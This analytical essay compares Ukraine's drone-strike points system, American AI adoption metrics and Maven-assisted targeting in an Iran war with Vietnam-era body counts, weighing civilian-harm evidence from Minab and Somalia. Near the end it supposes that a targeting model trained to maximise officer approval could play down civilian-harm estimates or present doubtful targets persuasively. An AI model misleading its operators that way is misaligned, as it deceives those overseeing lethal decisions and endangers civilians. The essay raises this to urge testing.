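Attrition still has a better chance of helping Ukraine than it had of helping the United States in Vietnam. The Viet Cong could reduce their losses by avoiding battle and waiting for the Americans to leave. If Russia reduced its losses by attacking less, it would also take less land, which is much of what Ukraine wants.

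Ukraine also has a front line, so anyone can compare the casualty figures with the territory gained or lost, and the comparison sometimes reflects poorly on the points system. In November 2025 Vitaliy Deynega, who founded the military charity Return Alive, asked why Ukraine was still losing towns and villages if its drone crews had become so efficient. dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints* quotes his complaint that units get no points for keeping the Russians from surrounding the city of Pokrovsk.

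By the spring of 2026, the Black Bird Group judged that the Russian offensive had clearly lost momentum since late 2025. Drones deserve some of the credit, but in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, one of its analysts attributes much more of the slowdown to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery.

### False claims and disputed credit

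Ukrainian crews have to show their target on video both before and after the strike, which removes one of the easiest ways to cheat. Without such video, an American platoon leader could report six made-up kills over the radio, and Colombian soldiers could murder a civilian and put a gun beside the body.

Some false claims still got through. In December 2024 one brigade reported more destroyed targets than Ukraine's most famous drone units, and neighbouring units objected. Butusov (2025) found in *Destruction rating* that the brigade had recorded some dead soldiers several times. It had also claimed to have destroyed two assault groups of four men, though the video did not show this, and an armoured vehicle that was undamaged. Supervision in Kyiv had weakened that month while control of drone distribution was being transferred. Officials deducted 300 points and let neighbouring units check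 each other's reports.

Butusov thought the brigade had still fought outstandingly well. The case shows that reviewers can miss duplicate and invented claims, but other units had a reason to expose them, because false points gave the brigade a larger share of the drones. Officers in Vietnam had less to gain from correcting another unit's body count.

Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said reviewers had rejected 40 percent of some units' claims for April 2026. dev.ua's *There are units in which out of 100 targets submitted* presents this as evidence that units inflate their results. Some probably do, but reviewers may also reject real hits because the video is poor. Brovdi has placed auditors in command posts to check claims before units submit them. He also said crews cannot confirm about 20 percent of their hits, for example when a drone destroys a building with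 soldiers inside.

Claims of widespread fraud need particular care. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* traces one video, which accused Ukrainian soldiers of uploading old or AI-generated footage, to Russian disinformation channels. Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency and has an interest in defending the system, but the documented cases involve duplicates and misjudged strikes, not faked videos.

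Even honest crews can waste effort in pursuit of points. A soldier named Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Shevko reports that some units withheld intelligence from neighbouring units. dev.ua's *It reminds me of football in the yard* quotes a reply to Fedorov comparing the programme to a game in which nobody passes the ball.

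Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, blamed the rivalry on a minority of selfish commanders. He told Shevko about a joint operation with another unit in which each commander insisted that the other take credit for a disputed vehicle. These accounts show that both rivalry and cooperation occur, but not which is more common.

### Targets further from the front

Early in 2026 Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a company in a Ukrainian brigade, argued that the points had drawn drone crews towards targeting infantry at the front. Meanwhile, Russian drone units were attacking Ukrainian vehicles, communications and drone crews well behind the front. He wanted Ukraine to attack the same kinds of Russian targets, at depths of 20 to 40 kilometres.

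Brovdi's own figures partly support this complaint. His forces struck targets at an average depth of only 1.44 kilometres, and infantry made up 39 percent of the targets, against a planned 30 percent. But he blamed a shortage of crews and requests from the army's corps commanders, who all wanted help against Russian infantry. Oleksandr Karpiuk, an officer in O'Leary's former brigade, agreed that Ukraine should strike deeper but pointed to technical obstacles. Russian jamming blocked the two radio frequencies that most Ukrainian attack drones used for video, and Russian crews shot down reconnaissance drones within 15 to 20 minutes.

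The points may have made a bad situation worse, but crews would have struggled to reach distant targets however many points those targets were worth. Raising the points for a target is more likely to help when crews can already hit it but prefer others. Karpiuk had made a stronger case against the point values in 2025, when he told Shevko that crews no longer had an incentive to hunt the air defence systems that shot down Ukraine's most expensive drones.

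Crews can also miss out on points because they cannot prove a strike. A pilot from the 411th regiment told Shevko that missions 10 to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines did not count if nobody could film the result. Offering more points for distant targets will not help a crew that cannot get this footage. The April 2026 changes addressed part of this problem by rewarding crews for finding Russian drone operators at any distance from the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*.

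### Whether strong units pull further ahead

Fedorov has described the programme as a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which units earn drones by killing infantry, then use them to kill more infantry. A pilot named Denys told Shevko that the programme was like football's Premier League, because a unit that started without enough equipment could never catch up.

The totals suggest that points alone would not widen the gap. By November 2026 units had received about 774,000 items through the marketplace since it opened, while they had made more than 2 million hits in 2026 alone. That is fewer than 4 items for every 10 hits, and many drones destroy themselves when they strike. Suppose that two equally skilled units each get 60 drones a month from ordinary supplies and earn 4 more for every 10 they used the month before:

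| Month | Well-equipped unit | Poorly equipped unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 |
| 2 | 140 | 80 |
| 3 | 116 | 92 |
| 4 | 106 | 97 |

The gap shrinks because neither unit earns enough to replace what it uses. The gap would last if ordinary supplies and donations also favoured the famous units, or if the best crews earned far more than the average. A unit in a quiet sector has few targets, so it earns little even if its crews are excellent. One critic asked Shevko what would happen if the Russians then attacked that sector.

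Giving more drones to the crews that use them best may still be sensible, but a unit's score depends on its sector and equipment as well as its skill. Shevko reports that some commanders have raised their scores by moving drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, leaving their own positions exposed.

### Surrender and the video record

Sir Rich Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, visited Ukrainian command posts in the summer of 2026. In one, he watched a screen that added each confirmed kill to the totals for the day, week and month. The count rose by eight in two hours. Parker (2026) reports in *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine 'kill zone'* that Knighton admired the Ukrainians' resolve but was troubled by the "gamification of killing". Better verification would not remove that unease, because he was not objecting to false reports.

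A more specific danger is that points could reward killing soldiers who are trying to surrender. The Washington Post describes two videos that Ukraine's Spartan Brigade submitted for points in April 2026. In one, a Russian soldier notices a drone almost on top of him, throws up his hands and starts to run. In the other, he lies motionless on the ground. The law of war protects a soldier who clearly shows that he wants to surrender and does not try to escape. This man may have been surrendering or panicking, and one case cannot show how often such killings happen or whether points make them more likely.

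The points give crews a reason to take prisoners. In mid-2025 a capture earned ten times as many points as a kill, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own. A crew that was certain of a kill and thought only about points would do better to attempt a capture whenever the chance of success was above one in ten. But a drone cannot take hold of a man, and its crew is several kilometres away, so the chance may be lower than that if no ground troops or robots are near enough to bring him in.

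Two US Army lawyers argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that the video requirement can help enforce the law of war because it gives investigators a record to examine. They also warn that a crew seeking points might strike on incomplete intelligence, and that a unit free to choose what it submits could leave out a questionable attack. Reviewers who see only the submitted strikes would then miss the ones that most needed investigating.

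## What military AI programmes count as success

Ukraine rewards drone crews for confirmed hits. In American military AI, the clearest link between numbers and rewards is in project funding. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War), issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He ordered the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to devise measures of how much people use AI systems and how much those systems affect missions. Officials are to base decisions to fund or drop projects "principally" on these measures.

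Numbers of this kind can describe activity, output or outcomes. Activity is what people put into a programme, such as money or hours of use. Output is what a tool or a force produces, such as strikes or target nominations, which are proposals by a person or a program that something be considered for attack. An outcome is a change in the war itself, such as in how many missiles the enemy has left or how many civilians have died. Activity and output both measure performance, but only outcomes can show whether a force is getting closer to its goal.

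### Speed and usage in the American strategy

Hegseth's strategy is most specific about activity. He wrote that "speed wins" and told officials to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". Seven "pace-setting projects", which range from new ways of fighting to AI agents for office work, must report monthly on how quickly they deploy their systems. Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release. Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX that the speed measures would become benchmarks for programmes across the department (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

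The strategy leaves the AI office to define "mission impact". The office could choose a real outcome measure, such as fewer aircraft lost, but usage is much easier to count. An office that needs money next year can raise its usage figures within weeks by telling staff to log in.

The strategy also threatens the budgets of exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI. An officer planning an exercise therefore has a reason to include AI whether or not it helps. These rules are good evidence that the department intended to reward the use of AI, but they do not show that anyone has yet changed a plan to satisfy them.

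Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want. Judging whether the military tested a model properly takes an expert, so it is harder than checking whether the model arrived within 30 days.

The projects were supposed to give their first demonstrations by July. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the department missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. They also criticise a June 2026 presidential memorandum that made the reliability and control of AI one of its four pillars but named no office responsible for it and directed no funding to it.

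Adoption figures came sooner than the demonstrations. GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That is more than half of the three million people the strategy set out to reach, which is impressive for a site launched in December, but the count does not distinguish daily users from people who tried the site once.

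Spending is growing even faster. WRTV's *Pentagon's 2027 budget proposes big spending on munitions for Iran conflict* describes a programme for systems such as drones and AI-enabled weapons that began in late 2025 with $225 million. The 2027 request is roughly 24,000 percent higher, or about $54 billion. A request is only a plan to spend, and the Afghan reconstruction projects showed that even completed spending can be a poor measure of results.

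### Where Maven's figures come from

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to label objects in drone video. The current system combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and intelligence reports on one screen. It can nominate targets, suggest which unit and weapon should attack them, and produce new target lists after reviewing damage reports.

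On 9 March 2026, ten days into the American war with Iran, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg told senior officials that Maven would become a programme of record. Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026) explains that this status locks in Maven's long-term use across the military.

Most of Maven's headline figures come from officials who run or use the system. The first four figures in this table appear in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), and a report by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The next two appear in Kane and Chaudhry's article.

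| Figure | Who gave it | Setting | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September | James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official | Whole department, during and after the main Iran campaign | Activity |
| Use reached about 20 billion tokens in a day | Pentagon spokesperson | Iran war | Activity |
| Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems | The Pentagon's AI chief | Whole department | Activity |
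| AI tools turned processes of hours or days into seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the Iran campaign | Iran war | Activity |
| About 1,000 targets generated and ranked in 24 hours | The Washington Post | First day of the Iran war | Output |
| 5,000 targets in a day | Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* | Unclear | Output |
| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | The White House and the Pentagon | Iran war | Output |

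Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. If all 100,000 Maven users had been active on the busiest day, 20 billion tokens would have come to 200,000 each. Maven probably had fewer users at the time, which would make the average higher. Breaking Defense puts the upper end for an individual using AI heavily, for example to write code, at 250,000 a day. The typical staff officer is unlikely to have used Maven that intensively, so automated agents or a small group of heavy users probably accounted for most of the total. When Breaking Defense asked what this activity had produced in Iran, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples.

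The user totals don't distinguish people who wanted Maven from people whose commands signed them up. Mazol attributed the growth to demand, saying that "everybody wants this", and that may be right, since officers at war have little patience for software that wastes their time. But Feinberg had also told the whole military to adopt Maven. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its staff's access from 1 October, which could raise the number of users again.

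The 5,000 targets a day figure is far higher than any rate the military reported in Iran. The official total averages 342 targets a day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The 5,000 figure therefore more likely describes how many targets the system could process than how many the military attacked.

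Reports of the first day also mix up nominations and strikes. In Kane and Chaudhry's account, the military used Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude, to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. Al-Monitor reports that American forces struck more than 1,000. If both figures are right and refer to the same targets, officers attacked nearly every target on the list within a day. But planners may have chosen many of the first day's targets before the war, or reporters may have described a single figure in two ways. The share of nominations that officers rejected would be a much better measure of human review than either total.

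One official did claim an outcome. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) takes its title from a remark by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. Preventing losses is the kind of result that would justify a military tool, but checking his claim would require an estimate of how many aircraft Iran would have hit without it.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

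The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 alongside Israeli attacks and ended in a ceasefire 38 days later. Officials published a running total of targets struck. According to Defence Industry Europe, the total had passed 5,500 when Admiral Cooper described the campaign's AI tools in March. It reached 12,300 on 1 April and more than 13,000 by the ceasefire.

A running total can never fall, so it looks like progress every day, even when the pace is slowing, as it was here. Cooper spoke on about the twelfth day, which implies about 460 targets a day up to then and about 320 a day over the next three weeks. The slowdown could have meant that Iran had few important targets left, that the rest were harder to find, or that the Americans were saving ammunition.

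After the ceasefire, the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) presented the total as part of a victory "by the numbers", along with more than 10,200 flights. It listed seven categories of target, including air defences, naval targets and mines. Those categories account for about 7,500 targets, so more than 40 percent of the total falls outside them.

Officials cited outcomes as well as strike counts. The White House stated that Iran's air force had gone from between 30 and 100 flights a day to none, and that the United States had destroyed 150 warships. Observers outside the government could check at least some of these outcomes. But officials often went straight from reporting output to claiming an outcome. In Lopez (2026), *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished*, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, lists the air defence, missile and drone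 sites that American forces struck and adds that "all of these systems are gone", although he had just said that about 80 percent of air defences had been destroyed.

Maven's part in these strikes is much less clear than their total number. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that the system supported "almost all of the 13,500 U.S. strikes". He cites a Reuters story of 20 March, but the total was only 12,300 on 1 April, so that story cannot have been the source of the 13,500. The White House and the Pentagon gave a figure of "over 13,000" targets, not strikes. A target can be hit by several strikes, although journalists often use the two words interchangeably.

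The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that the operation had "leveraged" Maven to conduct strikes across the whole battlefield. That could mean that the software nominated a target, recommended a weapon or merely displayed a map. Al-Monitor assumes from the pace of the strikes that Maven played a central role, but extra aircraft and ammunition can also increase the pace. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed. Its speed probably mattered most for the 4,000 "dynamic" targets, which emerged after aircraft had taken off and left planners little time.

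Officials used the total to persuade the public that the campaign had succeeded. Officers in Vietnam rewarded battalions for reporting more dead, but the officials' statements do not show that commanders in this campaign rewarded units for striking more targets.

### What Iran had left

Intelligence reports soon gave a less favourable picture of the campaign. At the beginning of April, when the total had reached 12,300, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues) reported that about half of Iran's missile launchers and half of its drone capabilities had survived. Israeli officials estimated that only 20 to 25 percent of the launchers were operational. Much of the disagreement was about definitions, since the Israelis left out launchers that bombing had buried or trapped in tunnels, while the American count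 may have included them.

By May, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran still had about 70 percent of both its mobile launchers and its prewar missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times report, adds that Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. If these estimates are right, the White House was wrong to announce in April that the United States had destroyed the majority of Iran's missiles and launchers.

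The Pentagon had few bombs that could reach deep bunkers and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia, so planners often chose to seal the entrances instead. Each attack added to the number of targets struck, but Iran could dig the entrances out again, just as North Vietnam had repaired its bombed trucks.

The rise from half to 70 percent may reflect this digging, a better estimate or a change in what the agencies counted. The figures came from anonymous officials, and the White House called anyone who believed that Iran had rebuilt its military "delusional". Analysts wrote these assessments in secret for policymakers, so they had less reason than a press office to make the war look like a success or a failure, though intelligence agencies can still be wrong.

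The Pentagon preferred to cite Iran's rate of fire, which Hegseth said on 19 March had fallen by 90 percent. This is closer to an outcome than a count of strikes, because fewer missiles in the air means less danger to people on the ground. It is a poor guide to what Iran had left, though. If half of the launchers survived, a fall of 90 percent means that each surviving launcher was firing at a fifth of the earlier rate, on average:

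0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.20

Some of those launchers were stuck underground, and others may have been hiding or saving missiles. Iran could choose to fire less, so a quiet week did not prove that it was unable to attack.

Britzky and colleagues' sources agreed that the campaign had degraded Iran's forces, killed senior leaders and largely destroyed the regular navy. But the number of targets struck was a poor measure of how much of Iran's missile force had survived.

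### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials who counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Iranian authorities have given figures from 155 to more than 175. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

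An initial American military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon had not published a final conclusion by July. Press reports blamed out-of-date intelligence, which fits the site's history. According to Hudson, the school had a public website with photographs of its pupils.

AI's role is much less certain. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, says it is unclear whether AI played any part. But in describing a preliminary assessment by US Central Command, he also writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not supervised adequately. That would be a very serious finding, but it needs confirmation. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and blamed "human error in wartime". They had an interest in saying so, because Feinberg's letter had committed the military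 to Maven two days before the newspaper published their comments on 11 March.

Both accounts could be right. Someone might have failed to update a map years ago, and a program might then have nominated the building because the map still placed it inside a military base. Or a planner might have chosen it without AI. To find out, investigators would need records of who or what first nominated the building, how old the information was, and what the approving officer saw.

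The pace of the attack does not show whether officers checked the targets carefully either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but hundreds of officers can check different targets at the same time, and some may have approved their targets weeks earlier. Critics such as Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without questioning it. The worry is reasonable, but showing that this happened in Minab would take evidence about the people who approved that strike.

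According to Al-Monitor, the school was one of more than 1,000 targets that American forces struck that day. The missile seems to have hit the building it was aimed at, so the attack would count as a success if success were measured by the number of targets struck.

Poor data can undermine any program that nominates targets. Hudson cites a 2024 warning by Human Rights Watch that digital tools used by Israel's military in Gaza relied on incomplete data and inexact estimates, which could put more civilians at risk. If the tools did rely on such data, a faster system would give officers more doubtful nominations to check. The warning is about the quality of the targets, so it doesn't show whether Israeli commanders pressed their staff to produce more of them.

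### Maven's arrival in Somalia

The best attempt so far to compare civilian harm before and after Maven covers its early use in Somalia. The monitoring group Airwars published the analysis with The Intercept in November 2026, in two versions: Shabibi (2026), *Maven's dawn*, and Shabibi (2026), *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

American special forces had been fighting the jihadist group al-Shabaab in Somalia for a decade when Maven arrived at their base at Baledogle in December 2017. Airwars compared alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

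| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. Maven may still have contributed to the 35 deaths, because its purpose was to help the military find more targets, and it may have been one reason for the extra strikes.

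The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by about 6 percentage points, but with so few strikes the margin of error is about 11 points in either direction. The rise could easily be due to chance.

Changes in American policy are an even bigger obstacle to blaming Maven. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Either change could have increased strikes and civilian deaths even if software played no part.

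The looser rules came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period combines 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. It would be better to compare only those nine months with the period after Maven arrived, when the looser rules were still in force, but nine months probably contain too few strikes for a clear answer. Comparing strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not would be better still, but the military has kept secret which ones used it.

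The military may also have chosen Somalia partly because mistakes there attracted less attention. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. If so, commanders may have been taking more risks there for reasons unrelated to AI.

The casualty records have weaknesses too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The last year of the comparison may therefore reflect a change in who collected the reports. Other countries also carry out attacks in Somalia. An article on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, warns that broad criteria help reveal covert American strikes but can also lead researchers to blame the United States for attacks by others.

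Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for supporters' claims that Maven reduced harm or made strikes more accurate. He does not claim to have proved that Maven caused the deaths. The data justify his conclusion, though they are also consistent with a small improvement that the looser rules outweighed.

### Why more strikes do not show greater precision

A Palantir spokesperson replied to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Better information could certainly help an officer avoid a school or a family home. Testing the claim requires a rate:

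share of strikes that harm civilians = strikes that harm civilians ÷ all strikes

The number of targets struck is only the denominator of this fraction, so a count of thirteen thousand strikes doesn't show whether they were more or less precise than those of earlier wars. Even if precision improved, the number of deaths might not fall. In Somalia, strikes rose so much that deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 percent just to keep total deaths at 25.

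Laboratory accuracy cannot fill the gap either. According to Manson, the first Maven models correctly detected objects less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. They may have done better in Somalia, because developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Today's models are far more capable, but a detection score measures only whether the software recognised an object, which is the first step in deciding whether to attack it.

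A raid in the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019 shows the difference. While American troops attacked the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends, and Barakat lost an arm.

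The US military rejected Barakat's account and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the fatal mistake was to treat the people inside it as enemies. A programme that counted correct detections would have recorded a success.

The Defense Department publishes some information about outcomes. In the annual report on civilian casualties that Congress requires, it accepted in August 2026 that two strikes in Yemen the previous year had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). For Somalia, US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025, although it had acknowledged 106 strikes there by 3 December 2026, according to DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes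 in Somalia* (2026). Anyone repeating the Airwars comparison for 2026 could use the command's strike count but would need another source for the number of deaths.

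## Which lessons from Vietnam carry over to military AI

In *One Month at War With Iran*, Maginnis (2026), a retired Army officer, likens the Trump administration's tallies of strikes and sunken ships to the body counts of Vietnam. He thinks no president could learn from either kind of number whether he was winning. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) uses the body count to warn planners against relying too heavily on algorithms, although he values AI's ability to draft several plans quickly. In *How data wrecked American warfare*, Pimentel (2025) goes further and says McNamara believed that the right data could solve any problem. That description doesn't fit McNamara's 1966 warning about the enemy's morale, which he had no way to count.

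The comparison is only as good as the conditions the two cases share. Four of them made the body count harmful:

1. Commanders could not easily observe whether they were getting closer to their goal.
2. They could easily count their output.
3. The people who reported the count gained from a high one.
4. The count influenced what the military did next.

| Condition | Body count in Vietnam | Ukraine's drone points | American AI targeting in Iran |
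|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hard to observe | Yes | Partly, since there is a front line | Partly |
| Output easy to count | Yes, but hard to verify | Yes, with video | Yes |
| Reporters gain from a high count | Yes, through promotion | Yes, through new drones | Programmes gain from use of AI, but rewards for strikes are unproven |
| Count guides later action | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

In Iran, the military goals were easier to observe than the political ones. FDD's Long War Journal (2026) reported that American forces had struck over 450 missile storage sites, but that Iran kept launching missiles throughout the campaign. Observers could see the launches but could not tell whether Iran's leaders were any closer to accepting American terms. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November.

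The comparison with Vietnam is weakest on rewards. An American programme can win funding by raising its usage figures, and Just Security describes a White House tempted to treat damage assessments as proof of strength, but no similar reward is known for units that struck more targets.

The evidence on whether the count guided the campaign is mixed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. But O'Connor also cites a report that Admiral Cooper told Washington in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. A battalion commander in the Mekong Delta who needed a high count would have found more targets or lowered his standard for what qualified as one, so Cooper's candour is evidence that the campaign did not simply repeat Vietnam. It also suggests that the list was a poor guide to victory,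 since Iran was still fighting after American forces had worked through most of it.

### Efficiency and the purpose of a strike

Armies can lose sight of their goal even if nobody inflates the numbers. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) borrow the historian Martin van Creveld's distinction between efficiency, which means saving time and labour, and efficacy, which means achieving the purpose of the war. Software builds a picture of the enemy from actions that sensors record, such as moving a vehicle. Sensors can't record why the enemy fights, so the picture leaves that out. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde argue that militaries then concentrate on processing the picture faster and mistake speed for success.

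Precision weapons rose from 8 percent of American munitions used in the 1991 Gulf War to 68 percent in Iraq in 2003, yet the 2003 precision strikes aimed at senior Iraqi leaders failed to kill them. The United States later sent Human Terrain Teams to study local culture in Iraq and Afghanistan, but commanders arguably set their work aside as remote surveillance became dominant. These cases show that efficient targeting is not enough to win a war, though they don't show that slower targeting would have done better.

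Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, is much keener on speed. In the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*, he lists time as "the most compelling performance metric" for AI in targeting, though he insists that human commanders make the final decision to use lethal force. But he defines "destroy" by outcome, as leaving the target unable to do its job for the rest of the mission. By that definition, American forces did not destroy a missile tunnel if Iran dug it out and used it again during the campaign, however quickly they had found and hit it.

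Faster analysis can also improve decisions. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Some of that information might have shown that a target was a mistake.

*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), published in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, starts from British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. A lawful strike can still divide an alliance or anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs. Summers thinks Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. He wants allied governments to redesign it and agree now on which judgements to reserve for people.

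Reserving the final decision for a person may not be enough to ensure human control. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a screen full of possible targets and aircraft with only minutes of fuel left. The software highlights one building, which narrows the options before the commander weighs them. An army that measured human control by how often commanders reject nominations would miss this problem, because commanders can't reject or choose options the software never showed them.

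### What software changes

Software can increase the number of targets without increasing the number of people who check them. Baker's *Kill Chain* (2026) describes Army exercises in which 20 soldiers using Maven handled as much targeting work as about 2,000 people had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2024 the stated goal was a thousand targeting decisions an hour. Divided among 20 soldiers, that is one decision per soldier every 72 seconds. The Iran campaign never came near that pace, according to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. An article in the Army War College's War Room (2026) predicts that systems relying on human decisions will perform worse as the decisions become faster and more complex.

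Baker's best evidence for slower review comes from Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers who led shifts in the coalition's air operations centre had tighter rules than the Americans and spent longer weighing risks. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. But they may have had easier targets or better luck, and their stricter rules may have mattered more than the extra time.

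A developer can also tune a model directly to a metric. MACV could raise the body count only through thousands of officers, some of whom ignored the pressure, but a developer can increase nominations everywhere at once by lowering one threshold. Training carries a subtler risk. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that a model may give operators the answers they want, for example by playing down estimates of civilian harm. If a company trains a model to maximise the share of nominations that officers approve, the model could raise that share by finding better targets or by describing doubtful ones more persuasively. This possibility should be tested for, though there is no evidence here that it has happened with Maven.

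Software can make auditing easier, however. A platoon leader's radio report left inspectors little to examine, but a targeting program can record where a nomination came from, how old the information was, what the approving officer saw and how long the officer looked at it.

The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 shows the value and limits of such records. In Baker's account, CIA analysts had the street address of a Yugoslav supply agency but worked out its location from outdated maps and chose the wrong building. Reviewers missed the error because each check relied on the last. A good log could have shown that all the checks relied on the same guess, but it could not have supplied the embassy's new address, which the State Department knew but the military's database lacked. Baker writes that the school in Minab was likewise listed as a military site in an intelligence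 database that nobody had updated since at least 2013.

### Sixty nominations or two hundred

A count can lead a programme to choose the wrong setting. In an invented example, software scores possible targets and nominates those above a threshold that its operators can change.

| Setting | Nominations | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| Loose | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |

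A manager who wants a high count will choose the loose setting, which yields more than three times as many nominations. It also yields more than twice as many right ones, so counting only those would not change the choice. To compare the settings properly, the manager has to consider the harm done by mistakes. Suppose that officers act on every nomination, and that each right one gains 1 and each wrong one costs c. The strict setting is better when

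54 − 6c > 120 − 80c

74c > 66

c > 0.89, approximately

| Cost of a wrong nomination (c) | Value of strict setting | Value of loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 80 |
| 1 | 48 | 40 |
| 5 | 24 | −280 |

Loosening the threshold adds 66 right nominations and 74 wrong ones, so most of the extra nominations are mistakes. An officer who thinks a wrong strike does at least as much harm as a right one does good should therefore choose the strict setting, even without knowing the exact value of c. But c is an average. Bombing an empty shed may waste only a missile, while bombing a school could do more harm than all the right nominations on the list do good.

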